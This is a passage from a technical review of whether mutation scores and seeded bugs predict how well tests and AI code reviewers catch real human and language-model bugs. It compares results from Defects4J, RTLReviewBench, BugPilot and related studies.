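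That 2017 study also questioned what it called the clean program assumption. Researchers tend to measure a suite on the fixed program and assume it would score the same on the buggy one. But a tester looking for an undiscovered bug has only the buggy program, whereas Just and colleagues had mutated the fixed versions.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) replied to the objection about size in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. Four of the eight authors had worked on the 2014 study, so they were partly defending their own results. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed. Adding a test can never lower a suite's mutation score or the number of bugs it catches, and developers often write one test for each thing a program does, so all three quantities tend to grow together. Large suites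 with low scores and small suites with high scores are rare in practice. On this view, experiments that build suites of a fixed size from randomly chosen tests compare suites that nobody would write.

Which side is right depends on what the score is for. A developer deciding how to spend the next hour wants to know whether tests aimed at mutants catch more bugs than the same number of other tests, so the comparison has to account for suite size. For that purpose, the high-scoring suites in Papadakis and colleagues' data are encouraging. An evaluator who wants to know which of two finished suites will catch more bugs has less reason to account for size, since it doesn't matter to them whether a suite catches more because it is larger.

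### A replication with tests that language models wrote

The earlier studies used tests from human developers and older test-writing tools. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the analysis with tests written by language models. They chose 318 buggy methods (functions belonging to a Java class) from all 17 projects now in Defects4J, and 11 models of the 2025 generation, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. They ran two of the models both with and without a separate reasoning step, which made 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one test suite from the fixed version of every method and one from the buggy version, for a total of 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests.

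A suite caught a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed method and failed on the buggy one. The researchers computed two mutation scores. The raw score is the fraction of all the method's mutants that the suite killed, and the normalised score is the fraction killed among only the mutants in code that the tests ran.

They then calculated the correlation between mutation score and bugs caught in three ways, and the result depends heavily on the choice. An invented example shows why. Three models write tests, and someone scores each model on three random batches of methods. In each cell, the first number is the mutation score and the second is the share of real bugs caught, both in percent.

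| Model | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 20 | 55, 26 | 60, 20 | 55, 22 |
| B | 55, 26 | 60, 20 | 65, 26 | 60, 24 |
| C | 60, 28 | 65, 22 | 70, 28 | 65, 26 |

Model A's batches with the lowest and highest mutation scores catch the same share of bugs, and the correlation between the two measures across its batches is 0. The same is true of B and C. But the averages in the last column rise together, by 5 points of mutation score for every 2 points of bugs caught, so the correlation across models is 1. Pooling all nine batches gives a correlation of 0.35. In this example, the mutation score ranks the models perfectly but doesn't help predict which of a model's batches will catch more bugs.

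The real data show a milder version of this pattern. The table gives the correlation between the raw mutation score and the share of bugs caught, for tests that the models wrote from fixed code.

| View | One data point | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 100 random methods, with suites from any model | 0.475 |
| Within one model | 100 random methods, with suites from that model | below 0.4 for every model |
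| Across models | one model's average over its suites | 0.863 |

The within-model correlation measures whether the methods with high mutation scores are also the methods whose bugs the tests catch. Each model wrote only one suite from the fixed version of each method, so its batches differ only in which methods they contain. Methods differ in how easy their mutants are to kill and, separately, in how obscure their real bug is, so a weak correlation is not surprising. The correlation does not show whether mutation scores can identify the better of two suites for the same method, which is what a developer would usually want to know.

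The result across models rests on 13 data points. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 0.96 for the true correlation, but this interval is too narrow because two pairs of points each come from a single model with reasoning on and off. The result also depends on the formula. With the normalised score, the correlation falls to 0.493 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.087).

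That drop suggests that much of the 0.863 comes from how much code the tests run. Branch coverage, the share of the program's either-or decisions that the tests have taken both ways, had a correlation of 0.861 with bugs caught across the same models. Coverage would therefore have ranked these 13 settings about as well as mutation testing, which is far slower because the tests have to run again for the mutants. Just and colleagues had found a clear advantage for mutation scores, but they compared them with statement coverage and used other kinds of tests.

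### Why suite size mattered less

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that the number of tests explained their results. Across models, the number of tests had a correlation of 0.185 with the raw mutation score, which could easily be chance with only 13 points. When they cut every suite to 3, 5 or 10 randomly chosen tests, the correlation across models between mutation score and bugs caught was 0.702, 0.695 and 0.833, respectively.

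They attribute the difference from Papadakis and colleagues to how the test suites were built. In the older design, a researcher picks a size and fills the suite at random from a large pool of tests. Each test covers a small part of the program, so a bigger suite almost automatically covers more, kills more mutants and catches more bugs. In the new design, a language model writes about ten tests for one method, with the exact number left to the model. It writes more tests for methods with more cases to check, so a longer suite is not necessarily more thorough.

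The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the replication changed who wrote the tests, how the researchers built suites and what they correlated, all at once. It included no human-written suites treated in the same way, so it can't show whether human tests, sampled method by method, would behave like those from language models. When suite size was fixed, the correlations in the combined and within-model views were weak, much as in the older study. The disagreement comes mostly from the comparison across models, which the older study did not make.

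### Code that already contains the bug

All of these correlations come from tests that a model wrote while looking at correct code. That suits regression testing, where the program works now and the tests catch mistakes in later changes. But programmers often want tests because the code may already be wrong.

A mutation score has no meaning when the original program is already buggy. A test can kill a mutant only if it passes on the original program, so the evaluator has to throw out any test that exposes the bug, and the score would rate only the tests that missed it. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not compute mutation scores for buggy code. They did compute coverage, and in all three views it correlated weakly with bugs caught.

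Models also tend to write tests that match the code they are given, even when that code is wrong. One Defects4J method compares two pieces of text and should return true whenever the characters match, but the buggy version returns false if Java stores the texts as different types. A model given the fixed method wrote a test requiring that "abc" equal "abc" across two types, but when given the buggy method, it wrote the same test with the opposite expectation. The second test passes on the buggy program and would fail once someone fixed the bug.

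### Forecasting catches and ranking methods

Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, checked mutation scores both as forecasts and as rankings. They rated eight methods for ordering tests so that bugs show up as early as possible, each on the 357 Defects4J bugs and on more than 35,000 mutants.

As forecasts, the mutant scores were too high by about 20% on average, but too low by about 3% after the researchers removed trivial and redundant mutants. The size and direction of the error thus depend on which mutants an evaluator keeps, and without real bugs to compare with, the evaluator cannot tell which mixture is right. The agreement that Andrews and colleagues found in Space, 75% against 77%, may be partly due to the particular program and mutation operators.

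In some programs the rankings also changed, and the method that did best on mutants was not the one that did best on real bugs. Ordering tests differs from scoring a whole suite because it depends on where in the program the bugs are, and tools spread mutants more evenly than people spread mistakes. Even so, a small lead on mutants is weak evidence of a lead on real bugs.

If one test suite has a much higher mutation score than another for the same correct code, that is reasonable evidence that it would catch more human bugs. However, a score of 80% does not mean that a suite would catch 80% of the mistakes programmers make. Even a suite that kills every common mutant might miss some of the 63 Defects4J bugs for which Just and colleagues could find no suitable mutation operator.

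## Can mutants stand in for the bugs that language models make?

Mutants are probably somewhat easier to catch than the bugs language models make, but the evidence is thinner than for human bugs. In the best comparison, both kinds of bug came from the same hardware designs, and reviewers missed three times as many model bugs as mutants, though they missed few of either. Other studies report larger gaps, but they compare bugs in very different code or pick out the hardest model bugs before testing. In an older study from OpenAI, the planted bugs were harder to catch.

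Mutants may differ from the bugs that language models make because mutation operators imitate the slips of a competent programmer. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* that a model's errors often have other causes, such as a vague or contradictory prompt.

### One hardware design, two bugs

Yasir Mahmud built *RTLReviewBench* to measure how well language models review code in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, without running it. A reviewer model gets an English specification and one Verilog module, and must call the module correct or buggy, or abstain. Mahmud tested twelve reviewers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta.

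Evaluators discard a test that fails on correct code, but a reviewer can catch every bug by calling everything buggy. Mahmud therefore also showed each reviewer the correct version of every module. Over 114 designs, the twelve reviewers missed 59 bugs and rejected 325 correct modules in total. GPT-4.1 missed only 2 of the 114 bugs but rejected 67 of the 114 correct modules.

Most of the bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open coding models from Alibaba. It had written each module from the specification, and the result compiled but failed the tests. One task was an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. The model wrote `~a ^ ~b`, which outputs 1 when the inputs differ, because inverting both inputs doesn't change whether they differ.

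The mutants and most of the model bugs came from a collection assembled for *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026). Each mutant is a correct module with one small change. The six mutation operators swap arithmetic or bitwise operators, swap "and" with "or", turn == into !=, exchange the two outcomes of a conditional expression, shift a constant by one, or remove the "not" from a reset condition.

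For 42 designs, Mahmud had both a model bug and a mutant of the same correct module, with the same specification. Designs differ in difficulty, so if the mutants in an unmatched comparison happened to be in shorter modules, reviewers would catch more of them for that reason alone. In the matched set, a difference in misses must come from the bugs themselves or from chance.

| | Model bugs | Mutants |
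|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve reviewers | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Missed by the eleven reviewers other than Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |
| Correct modules rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The last row is a check on the other two. The correct modules were identical in both rounds, so the rejection rates should differ only because of variation between runs. They differ by about 7 verdicts out of 504, compared with 19 for the misses.

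The reviewers caught 98.2% of the mutants and 94.4% of the model bugs, so using mutants inflated their score by 0.038 on a scale of 0 to 1. That is about half the average difference that Endres and colleagues found for postconditions, but the reviewers caught nearly all the bugs of both kinds, which left little room for a larger difference.

### Counting verdicts or counting designs

Mahmud tested the gap with the exact McNemar test, which is meant for paired results. Each pair is one reviewer's results on the two kinds of bug in one design. The test uses only the pairs where the reviewer caught one bug and missed the other, because the rest don't show which kind is harder to catch. If the two kinds were equally hard, the reviewer in these pairs would be equally likely to have caught either one.

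Reviewers missed 28 model bugs and 9 mutants. However many pairs they missed entirely, there must be 19 more pairs in which they missed only the model bug than pairs in which they missed only the mutant. If they missed both bugs in four pairs, for example, they missed only the model bug in 24 pairs and only the mutant in 5. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven in 29 tosses about once in 1,800 tries. Mahmud reports p < 0.001.

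The test assumes the splits are independent, but they are not. All twelve reviewers judged the same 42 model bugs, and a bug that fools one reviewer will often fool others. One bug can account for up to twelve misses, so three bugs could produce all 28.

A safer test would count each design once, according to whether more reviewers missed its model bug or its mutant. If more reviewers missed the model bug in 15 designs and the mutant in 4, the coin-toss calculation would give p ≈ 0.02. With 12 and 4 designs, it would give p ≈ 0.08. Mahmud does not break the misses down by design, but has released all the model responses, so anyone could do this calculation. Zhu and Ranawat gave no p-values for their own model failures for the same reason, as the 274 failures came from only 112 tasks.

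Ten of the twelve reviewers missed more model bugs than mutants, one missed equal numbers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one more mutant than model bugs. Llama made 9 of the 28 misses, but the gap remains without it. This is good evidence that other reviewers would also find these 42 model bugs harder than these 42 mutants. But all the matched model bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, and a stronger model might make subtler mistakes, or make the same ones less often.

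The choice of mutation operators matters too. In the full set of 50 mutants, the reviewers missed 10 of 600 cases. Six of those misses came from the operator that exchanges the two outcomes of a conditional expression. The reviewers missed 5.0% of the cases from that operator, almost the same rate as for model bugs, but only 0.8% from the other five operators. An evaluator who had used that operator alone might have found almost no gap between mutants and model bugs, but the 5.0% rate rests on ten designs, so it is only a hint.

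A reviewer can also call a buggy module buggy for the wrong reason, which does not count as a miss. Mahmud had other models check the reasons that reviewers gave when they correctly called a module buggy. About 94% of the 1,309 explanations named the real defect. Llama called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained only 41%. In one module, the reset took effect immediately when it should have waited for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module because of a legal construct, and neither mentioned the reset. Mahmud did not run this check on the mutants, so nobody knows whether the gap would grow or shrink if reviewers also had to give the right reason.

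### Six bugs that were not bugs

Mahmud started with 120 designs and looked at modules that had failed only a few of their tests' comparisons. Six of these worked as specified and failed only because of how the simulator ran them, so Mahmud removed them.

Three modules had the same logic as the correct module but contained an explicit delay, an instruction to wait before updating the output, so their answers arrived too late for the check. The other three differed from the correct module only at the start of the simulation. In two of these cases, the correct module set a starting value that the specification never asked for. In the third, the simulator skipped an update at time zero, which caused 2 mismatches in 100 comparisons. All twelve reviewers rightly called this third module correct.

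The reviewers accepted these modules in 59 of 72 verdicts, and each acceptance counted as a missed bug. The other 114 designs also accounted for 59 misses, so the six artifacts made up half of the total. Removing them lowered the miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. Before the audit, most reviewers had also seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from a fine-tuned version of the code generator, but the three delays caused all of these apparent misses.

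The six modules were in effect equivalent mutants, though no tool had made them, and counting them as natural bugs made natural bugs look harder to detect than they are. Two of the six designs also had a mutant, so leaving them in the matched comparison could have added as many as 24 false misses to the 28.

Seeded bugs have this problem too. Zhu and Ranawat asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to repair 79 mutants and compared each repair with the correct module over 200 clock cycles. By that measure, the model repaired 64.6% of them when it had the specification. The figure rose to 98.7% when they ignored only the first cycle, and a tool that proves circuits equivalent gave the same result.

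Some mislabelled modules may remain, since Mahmud inspected the suspicious failures by hand and did not run a proof tool on every pair. At least one module labelled correct is also doubtful, because all twelve reviewers rejected it and it did contradict its specification.

### Bigger gaps in looser comparisons

The gaps are larger and harder to interpret when the mutants and model failures are not matched. GPT-5.5 repaired 98.7% of Zhu and Ranawat's mutants but 81.5% of the 260 model failures they could score. When it was not given the specification, it repaired 91.1% of the mutants and 57.3% of the model failures. The mutants and model failures come from different mixes of designs, so some of the gap may be due to the model failures coming from harder designs.

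Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) give an extreme example in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. They had five models review changes to ordinary software and scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that are real with the share of real problems reported, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the five, scored 0.847 on 100 operator mutants and 0.066 on 50 real bug fixes from open-source projects.

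The real fixes were for bugs in human projects, so this comparison does not directly test model bugs. The mutants and real fixes also differed in almost every other way. The typical mutant was in a 5-line change and the typical real fix in a 117-line one. Kumar and colleagues also labelled the real bugs automatically, treating every passage that a fix removed or altered as the location of a bug, even though many fixes included reformatting and unrelated clean-up. On another collection of 50 real changes, where people had written down the problems, the same model scored 0.364, so much of the drop in score may come from the labels.

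In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of intention. They had Claude Sonnet 4 work in existing Python projects as a coding agent that could edit files and run commands. In one condition they told it to introduce a bug, which produced instructed bugs. In the other they told it to add a feature without breaking anything, and recorded an accidental bug, or model bug, whenever the project's tests failed afterwards. They then measured how often three models could repair each kind. For comparison, they also tested repairs of bugs made by rules, bugs made by rewriting functions, and code from before changes that human programmers had made.

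| Model doing the repair | Accidental | Instructed | Rules and rewrites | Human changes undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% | 54.6% | 65.9% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 53.4% | 67.8% | 77.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.5% | 13.4% | 29.4% | 32.8% |

Accidental bugs were much harder to repair than instructed ones for the two stronger models, but slightly easier for GPT-4o. An accidental bug came with a whole new feature, which changed an average of 4,376 tokens (word fragments) of code across four files, whereas an instructed bug came with 435 tokens of changed code in one or two files. A repairer therefore has more code to search when the bug is accidental, whether or not the mistake itself is subtle.

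The study also can't show whether tests catch accidental bugs less often, because Sonwane and colleagues included a bug only if the existing tests failed. When the tests still passed, they had the agent keep changing the code until the tests failed.

### Six thousand bugs that tests rarely trigger

In a much larger study, Hamidi and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria for choosing tests (statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation testing) lead to tests that find bugs in model-written code. Five models attempted more than 2,300 Python tasks, ten times from the original description and ten times from a version that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous or incomplete. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

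To find the faulty programs, the researchers had a language model write extra tests and compared each program's output with a reference solution's. They measured a fault's difficulty as the share of tests that do not expose it. A fault that changes the output on 4 of 20 tests has a difficulty of 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. They discarded every fault with a difficulty below 0.75, the cutoff Titcheu Chekam and colleagues had used, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task and model.

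| Stage | Programs |
|---|---|
| Written by the five models | 233,300 |
| Different from the reference on at least one test | 73,785 |
| Discarded as easy | 43,272 |
| Remaining hard faults | 30,513 |
| Hardest fault for each task and model | 6,066 |

Most model bugs were easy to expose. About 16% failed on more than 99% of the tests, and the median difficulty was 0.66, so a typical faulty program gave a wrong output on about a third of the tests. The results that follow apply to the 8% of faults that survived both filters, which were harder to expose.

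For each of the 6,066 faults, the researchers had a pool of about ten tests on average, all written by a language model. They drew tests from the pool at random and kept each one that raised the score on the chosen criterion, until the suite scored as high as the whole pool. So a suite selected for mutation testing killed every mutant that the pool could kill, but not necessarily every mutant. They repeated the selection 100 times for each fault and criterion.

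### Triggering a fault and detecting it

Hamidi and colleagues measured whether tests trigger faults and whether they detect them. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program's output differ from the correct program's. It detects the fault only if its oracle also rejects the faulty output.

The function that removes duplicated numbers shows the difference. The correct function turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,3,4], and the misreading gives [1,2,3,4]. Any test that runs the misreading on this list triggers the fault. A test that expects [1,3,4] fails, and the programmer learns that something is wrong. But if a language model wrote the test after reading the faulty code, and so expects [1,2,3,4], the test passes and the fault goes unnoticed.

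| Criterion used to choose tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation testing | 32.2% | 1.8% |

These averages give equal weight to each of the twenty combinations of model and task collection, although one collection supplied only 91 faults and another 3,925. Weighting every fault equally gives trigger rates of about 37%, 44% and 40%, which leads to the same conclusion. Mutation testing did best on one collection and branch coverage on another, both by small margins. On some collections, no criterion did clearly better than picking tests at random.

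The study's clearest result is that these tests often supplied an input that triggered the fault but then almost always accepted the wrong output. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same pattern in tests written from buggy Java code.

To see how much the faulty code contributed to low detection, Hamidi and colleagues took the tests that triggered a fault, hid the code, and asked a model to write new assertions from the task description alone. For suites chosen by mutation testing, average detection rose from about 2% to 8%. In the best case, GPT-5-mini's faults on a collection of library-heavy tasks, it rose from 1% to 28.6%. Even with an input that triggered the fault and no faulty code to copy, the model usually failed to write an assertion that caught the error.

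Oddly, detection did not change for suites chosen by statement or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues explain that the new assertions did not change the inputs. That explains why triggering stayed the same, but detection depends on the assertions, and better assertions should improve it whichever criterion selected the test. The unchanged figures probably reflect how the researchers ran this step, so they are weak evidence that mutation testing has an advantage here.

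### What the filter did to the result

The trigger rate of about a third depends heavily on the decision to keep only hard faults. If a suite has four independent tests, each with a 10% chance of triggering a particular fault, the chance that at least one triggers it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Before filtering, about one test in three triggers a fault of median difficulty, and the same suite would trigger such a fault 81% of the time.

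The filter is sensible, since a tester gains little from a method that finds bugs any test would find. But with the filter, the result describes hard bugs in general as much as model bugs. Hamidi and colleagues did not filter human bugs the same way, so their data can't show that model bugs are harder than human ones for the same tests.

Filtering for difficulty can also concentrate labelling errors. In Mahmud's audit, 5% of the designs had false labels, but they produced half of the misses, because it is very hard to find a bug in a correct design that was labelled buggy. Hamidi and colleagues counted any difference from the reference solution as a fault. When a task description doesn't specify the behaviour for some unusual input, a reasonable program may differ from the reference on that input alone. Few tests would trigger the difference, so the filter would favour the program. Hamidi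 and colleagues acknowledge that a defective reference could cause programs to be misclassified, but they report no audit of the final 6,066.

The faults that come from defective descriptions lie somewhere between natural and seeded bugs. A model that gets an incomplete description and guesses wrong is still trying to write correct code, so its mistake is a model bug by the definition used here, but the researchers planted the cause in the prompt. These faults may resemble what happens when a hurried user gives a vague request, but nobody can tell how closely without knowing how often real requests are that vague. Hamidi and colleagues do not report what share of the final faults came from the defective half.

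### The claim about coupling

In their introduction, Hamidi and colleagues suggest that mutants couple with the faults that people make but not with those that language models make. This would be an important finding, but the experiment did not measure it.

Measuring coupling requires starting from the bug. Just and colleagues did this when they checked whether a test that exposes a human bug also kills extra mutants. Hamidi and colleagues started from the mutants instead. They built suites that killed as many mutants as the pool of tests could, then checked whether those suites also triggered the fault. Even if few did, coupling could still be strong, because a suite can kill a coupled mutant with a test that misses the bug, as in the 29 February example.

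The result is better read as evidence that killing the available mutants does little to help find the hardest model bugs. Covering statements or branches also did little, so this limitation is not specific to mutants.

Zhao and colleagues ruled out mutation scores for buggy code. Hamidi and colleagues compute them anyway, ignoring assertions and counting a mutant as killed when its output differs from the unmutated program's. But when the unmutated program is wrong, its mutants are small changes to wrong code, and a test can kill them without using an input that reveals the original bug.

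### Planted bugs that were harder to find

Model bugs look hard in both RTLReviewBench and the work of Hamidi and colleagues, but an earlier comparison found the opposite. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) evaluated CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's code so that the people rating the code would notice more of them. The evaluation used two sets of bugs. Paid contractors created the first by inserting subtle errors into ChatGPT's answers. The second contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a rater had already noticed and described.

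The bugs that contractors inserted were harder for people to find than ChatGPT's own mistakes, and more severe. The way both sets were selected favoured this result. The contractors could consult a critic model while they worked, and were told to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. ChatGPT's own mistakes were included only because someone had caught them.

Natural bugs therefore look easy when a study keeps only those that somebody noticed, and hard when it keeps only those that few tests trigger. Mahmud's matched bugs were selected less strictly, since they had to fail a test suite but did not have to be hard or easy for a reviewer. This makes Mahmud's comparison the most informative, despite its small size.

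McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mostly on examples with inserted errors. Compared with ChatGPT, it improved more on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. But critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds of bug, and people preferred CriticGPT's reviews of natural bugs to those of human contractors in 63% of comparisons.

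The help did not extend to harder natural mistakes. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two ChatGPT solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They could not run the code, and reviews from an early critic gave them no significant help. The solutions came from sampling ChatGPT many times on problems near the limit of what it could solve, and the critic could not spot their bugs.

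## Why would a seeded bug be easier to catch?

Seeded bugs are probably easier to catch for several reasons, and no experiment has separated their effects. A seeded bug may be small and confined to one place, stand out from the surrounding code, or damage the output so badly that even a weak check rejects it. A natural bug may come from a misreading that the check's author shares, so the check may miss it. Some programs labeled as natural bugs are also correct, so mislabeling may explain part of the gap in catch rates.

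These explanations apply to different kinds of check. The size of a mistake matters to someone reading the code. A test only runs the code, so its chance of catching a bug depends on how many inputs give a wrong output, and a one-character mistake can affect almost all inputs or almost none.

### A wrong symbol or a wrong method

A mutant is wrong in one spot, but someone trying to solve a task can choose the wrong method, and then no single line is at fault.

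In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reused the specification from a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same program, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Coding agents made 69 attempts, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a screen of 200 random tests. On a million more inputs, 21 of those 48 gave a wrong answer at least once.

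One mistake recurred across agents and programming languages. Two of the fifteen conditions in the specification depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle through all three, which can be larger. For the points (0,0), (4,0) and (2,1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, while the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. A program that uses the second circle wrongly reports that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 2.2.

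The faulty code calculates a circle correctly, but it is the wrong circle, so swapping one operator in a correct program would not produce this bug. The mistake is also hard to trigger. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 of the million inputs, and a fault that appears on 400 inputs in a million would get past 200 random tests about 92% of the time. However, the screen had already removed programs that failed often, and Ron and colleagues planted no bugs for comparison. Their result shows that a natural bug can be a different algorithm, but not that such bugs are harder to catch than mutants.

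Code reviewers may also be better at spotting small, local mistakes. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects on 1 January 2025 and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had coding agents search the old code for bugs, and the best run found only 20.8% of those the maintainers had fixed. The agents also reported thousands of others, and a panel of language models that checked a sample of these confirmed 84% as real. The agents were finding real bugs, but a different mix from those the maintainers fixed.

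| Type of bug | Share of agents' findings | Share of maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Unhandled degenerate value | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| Missing branch for an input the program should support | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 0.7% | 5.1% |

The most common mutation operators produce wrong arithmetic and wrong comparisons, and agents reported these bugs almost twice as often as maintainers fixed them. To find a missing branch, a reviewer has to notice that something is absent. Mutation operators can create that kind of bug by deleting code, but not by only swapping symbols.

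This fits the idea that mutants resemble the bugs reviewers find easily, but the support is indirect. Local faults were over-represented among the agents' findings, but the five most over-represented types together made up just under half of them. The maintainers' list also reflects what their users ran into. More of the maintainers' bugs than the agents' appeared only in a particular environment (10.8% against 4.7%) or when a person looked at the output (3.8% against 0.7%). Maintainers may leave a wrong comparison unfixed for years because nobody has run into it, regardless of how hard it is to see. A more direct test would compare, across bug types, the share of the maintainers' bugs that agents found.

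If natural bugs were still harder to catch than seeded bugs of the same size, size would not explain the difference. Small natural bugs can be tricky, like the one in a Defects4J program that tested two numbers for zero by multiplying them.

### Bugs that agents made by accident

*BugPilot*, an October 2025 study by Sonwane and colleagues, reports the widest difference in size between planted and accidental bugs. The table shows the average size of each change and Claude Sonnet 4's repair rate. SWE-smith is the collection of bugs made by rules and rewrites, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real projects that human engineers confirmed were solvable.

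| Collection | Files changed | Tokens changed | Fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 1.2 | 394 | 66.9% |
| Human changes undone | 2.6 | 353 | 63.5% |
| Seeded bugs (SWE-smith) | 1.2 | 598 | 65.9% |
| Instructed bugs | 1.3 | 435 | 54.6% |
| Accidental bugs | 4.2 | 4,376 | 41.4% |

Accidental bugs were the largest and Claude Sonnet 4 fixed them least often, which fits the size explanation. But the researchers had partly chosen that size, because their prompt for adding a feature required a complex edit with at least two related changes in different files. About half of the files involved were new and about half of the added lines were documentation, so a repairer had less code to search than 4,376 tokens suggests.

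Size cannot explain the order of the other four rows. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed instructed bugs 11 percentage points less often than SWE-smith bugs, though the two kinds were about equally small. The likely reason is the prompt, which asked for bugs that nobody could reliably detect by reading the code and suggested techniques such as shared objects and global state. A language model used to sort the bugs by type put most of the instructed ones into those categories. The difficulty of planted bugs can evidently depend on the instructions.

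The main evidence against the idea that natural bugs are harder comes from human bugs. Sonwane and colleagues list a fix rate of 70.8% for SWE-bench Verified, higher than for any other collection. But that figure matches a run with a different scaffold, the software through which a model views files and runs commands. On the scaffold used for the other collections, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 66.9% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs, only a point above its rate on SWE-smith. GPT-4o fixed bugs from the two collections about equally often (29.3% and 29.4%), and GPT-5 fixed fewer of the human bugs (65.7% against 77.5%). So these human bugs were about as hard to fix as rule-made ones or somewhat harder, depending on the model.

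Results for instructed bugs also vary by model. GPT-4o, unlike the two stronger models, had more trouble fixing them than the accidental ones. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) is another exception, because models solved its synthetic bugs, which come from learning to reverse real fixes, less often than the human bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

Sonwane and colleagues also argue that accidental bugs make better training material, which they take as evidence that these bugs resemble real ones. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on successful repairs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Adding repairs of accidental bugs to the training data raised its score from 49.9% to 51.9%, while adding the same number of repairs of instructed bugs left it unchanged. With a smaller model, however, adding repairs of accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, so the benefit is small and uncertain.

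None of these rates measures how often a check catches a bug. A repairer starts with a report that something is wrong, and has to find the cause and change the code without breaking anything else. In *BugPilot*, a language model wrote that report from the output of the failing tests. A reviewer or a test has to establish whether there is a problem. A large change makes a cause harder to locate, but it may also break more behaviour and so be easier for a test to detect.

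### Public bugs and memory

Human bugs may also look easier than they are because models have seen the fixes in training. Historical bugs come from public projects, and the corrected code is public too. A model that saw the fix could repeat it without understanding the problem, or write a postcondition that fits the corrected code. Bugs that an agent has just made have no published fix to remember. Memorization would therefore make a comparison of the two understate how much easier seeded bugs are to catch.

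Memorisation does occur, but its effect on scores is hard to detect. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, built a benchmark from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects and checked whether models could reproduce the original changes. Three Claude models reproduced 14% to 19% of the sampled blocks almost word for word. They did not do measurably better on the projects they had memorised, but the uncertainty was 12 to 18 percentage points either way, so a sizeable effect is possible.

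Paina and colleagues tested whether agents benefited from having seen bug fixes in training. If so, agents should have found more of the bugs that maintainers fixed before the models' training data ended. The researchers found no such preference. The test could not rule out contamination for three newer models because their makers had not published when their training data ended.

So memory may contribute to the high fix rates on SWE-bench Verified, but there is no good evidence of how much. Researchers can reduce the problem by using bugs that maintainers fixed after a model's training cutoff, or by comparing models with earlier and later cutoffs on the same bugs.

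### Hidden in code that looks right

*RTLReviewBench* suggests that reviewers missed more model bugs than mutants because the model bugs looked more plausible. A mutant differs from correct code by one visible token, whereas a language model's bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. Mahmud calls this explanation plausible but did not test it.

Planted bugs in short functions are easy to see. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models from six companies review short Python and Java programs. In a typical case, a function for the greatest common divisor called itself with its arguments in the wrong order. The reviewing model traced the call for 35 and 21, which led to a call with 14 and 21, and found that every later call would repeat those values, so the function would never finish.

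The reviewers accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected buggy programs 3,643 times, and 99.5% of their explanations named the planted change. Language models graded the explanations after passing a control test in which they had to recognise explanations that blamed an unchanged line.

The comparable figure in *RTLReviewBench*, where most bugs were natural, was 94%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two studies used different reviewers and programming languages. The weaker reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* gave many of its wrong explanations, while the strongest almost always named the real defect. Farrag would have needed natural bugs in the same functions to show that planting the bugs caused the difference.

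Bugs that models write in whole projects are far harder to spot. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review changes that agents had submitted as complete, half of which were wrong. The reviewers could write and run tests, but seven of the ten accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

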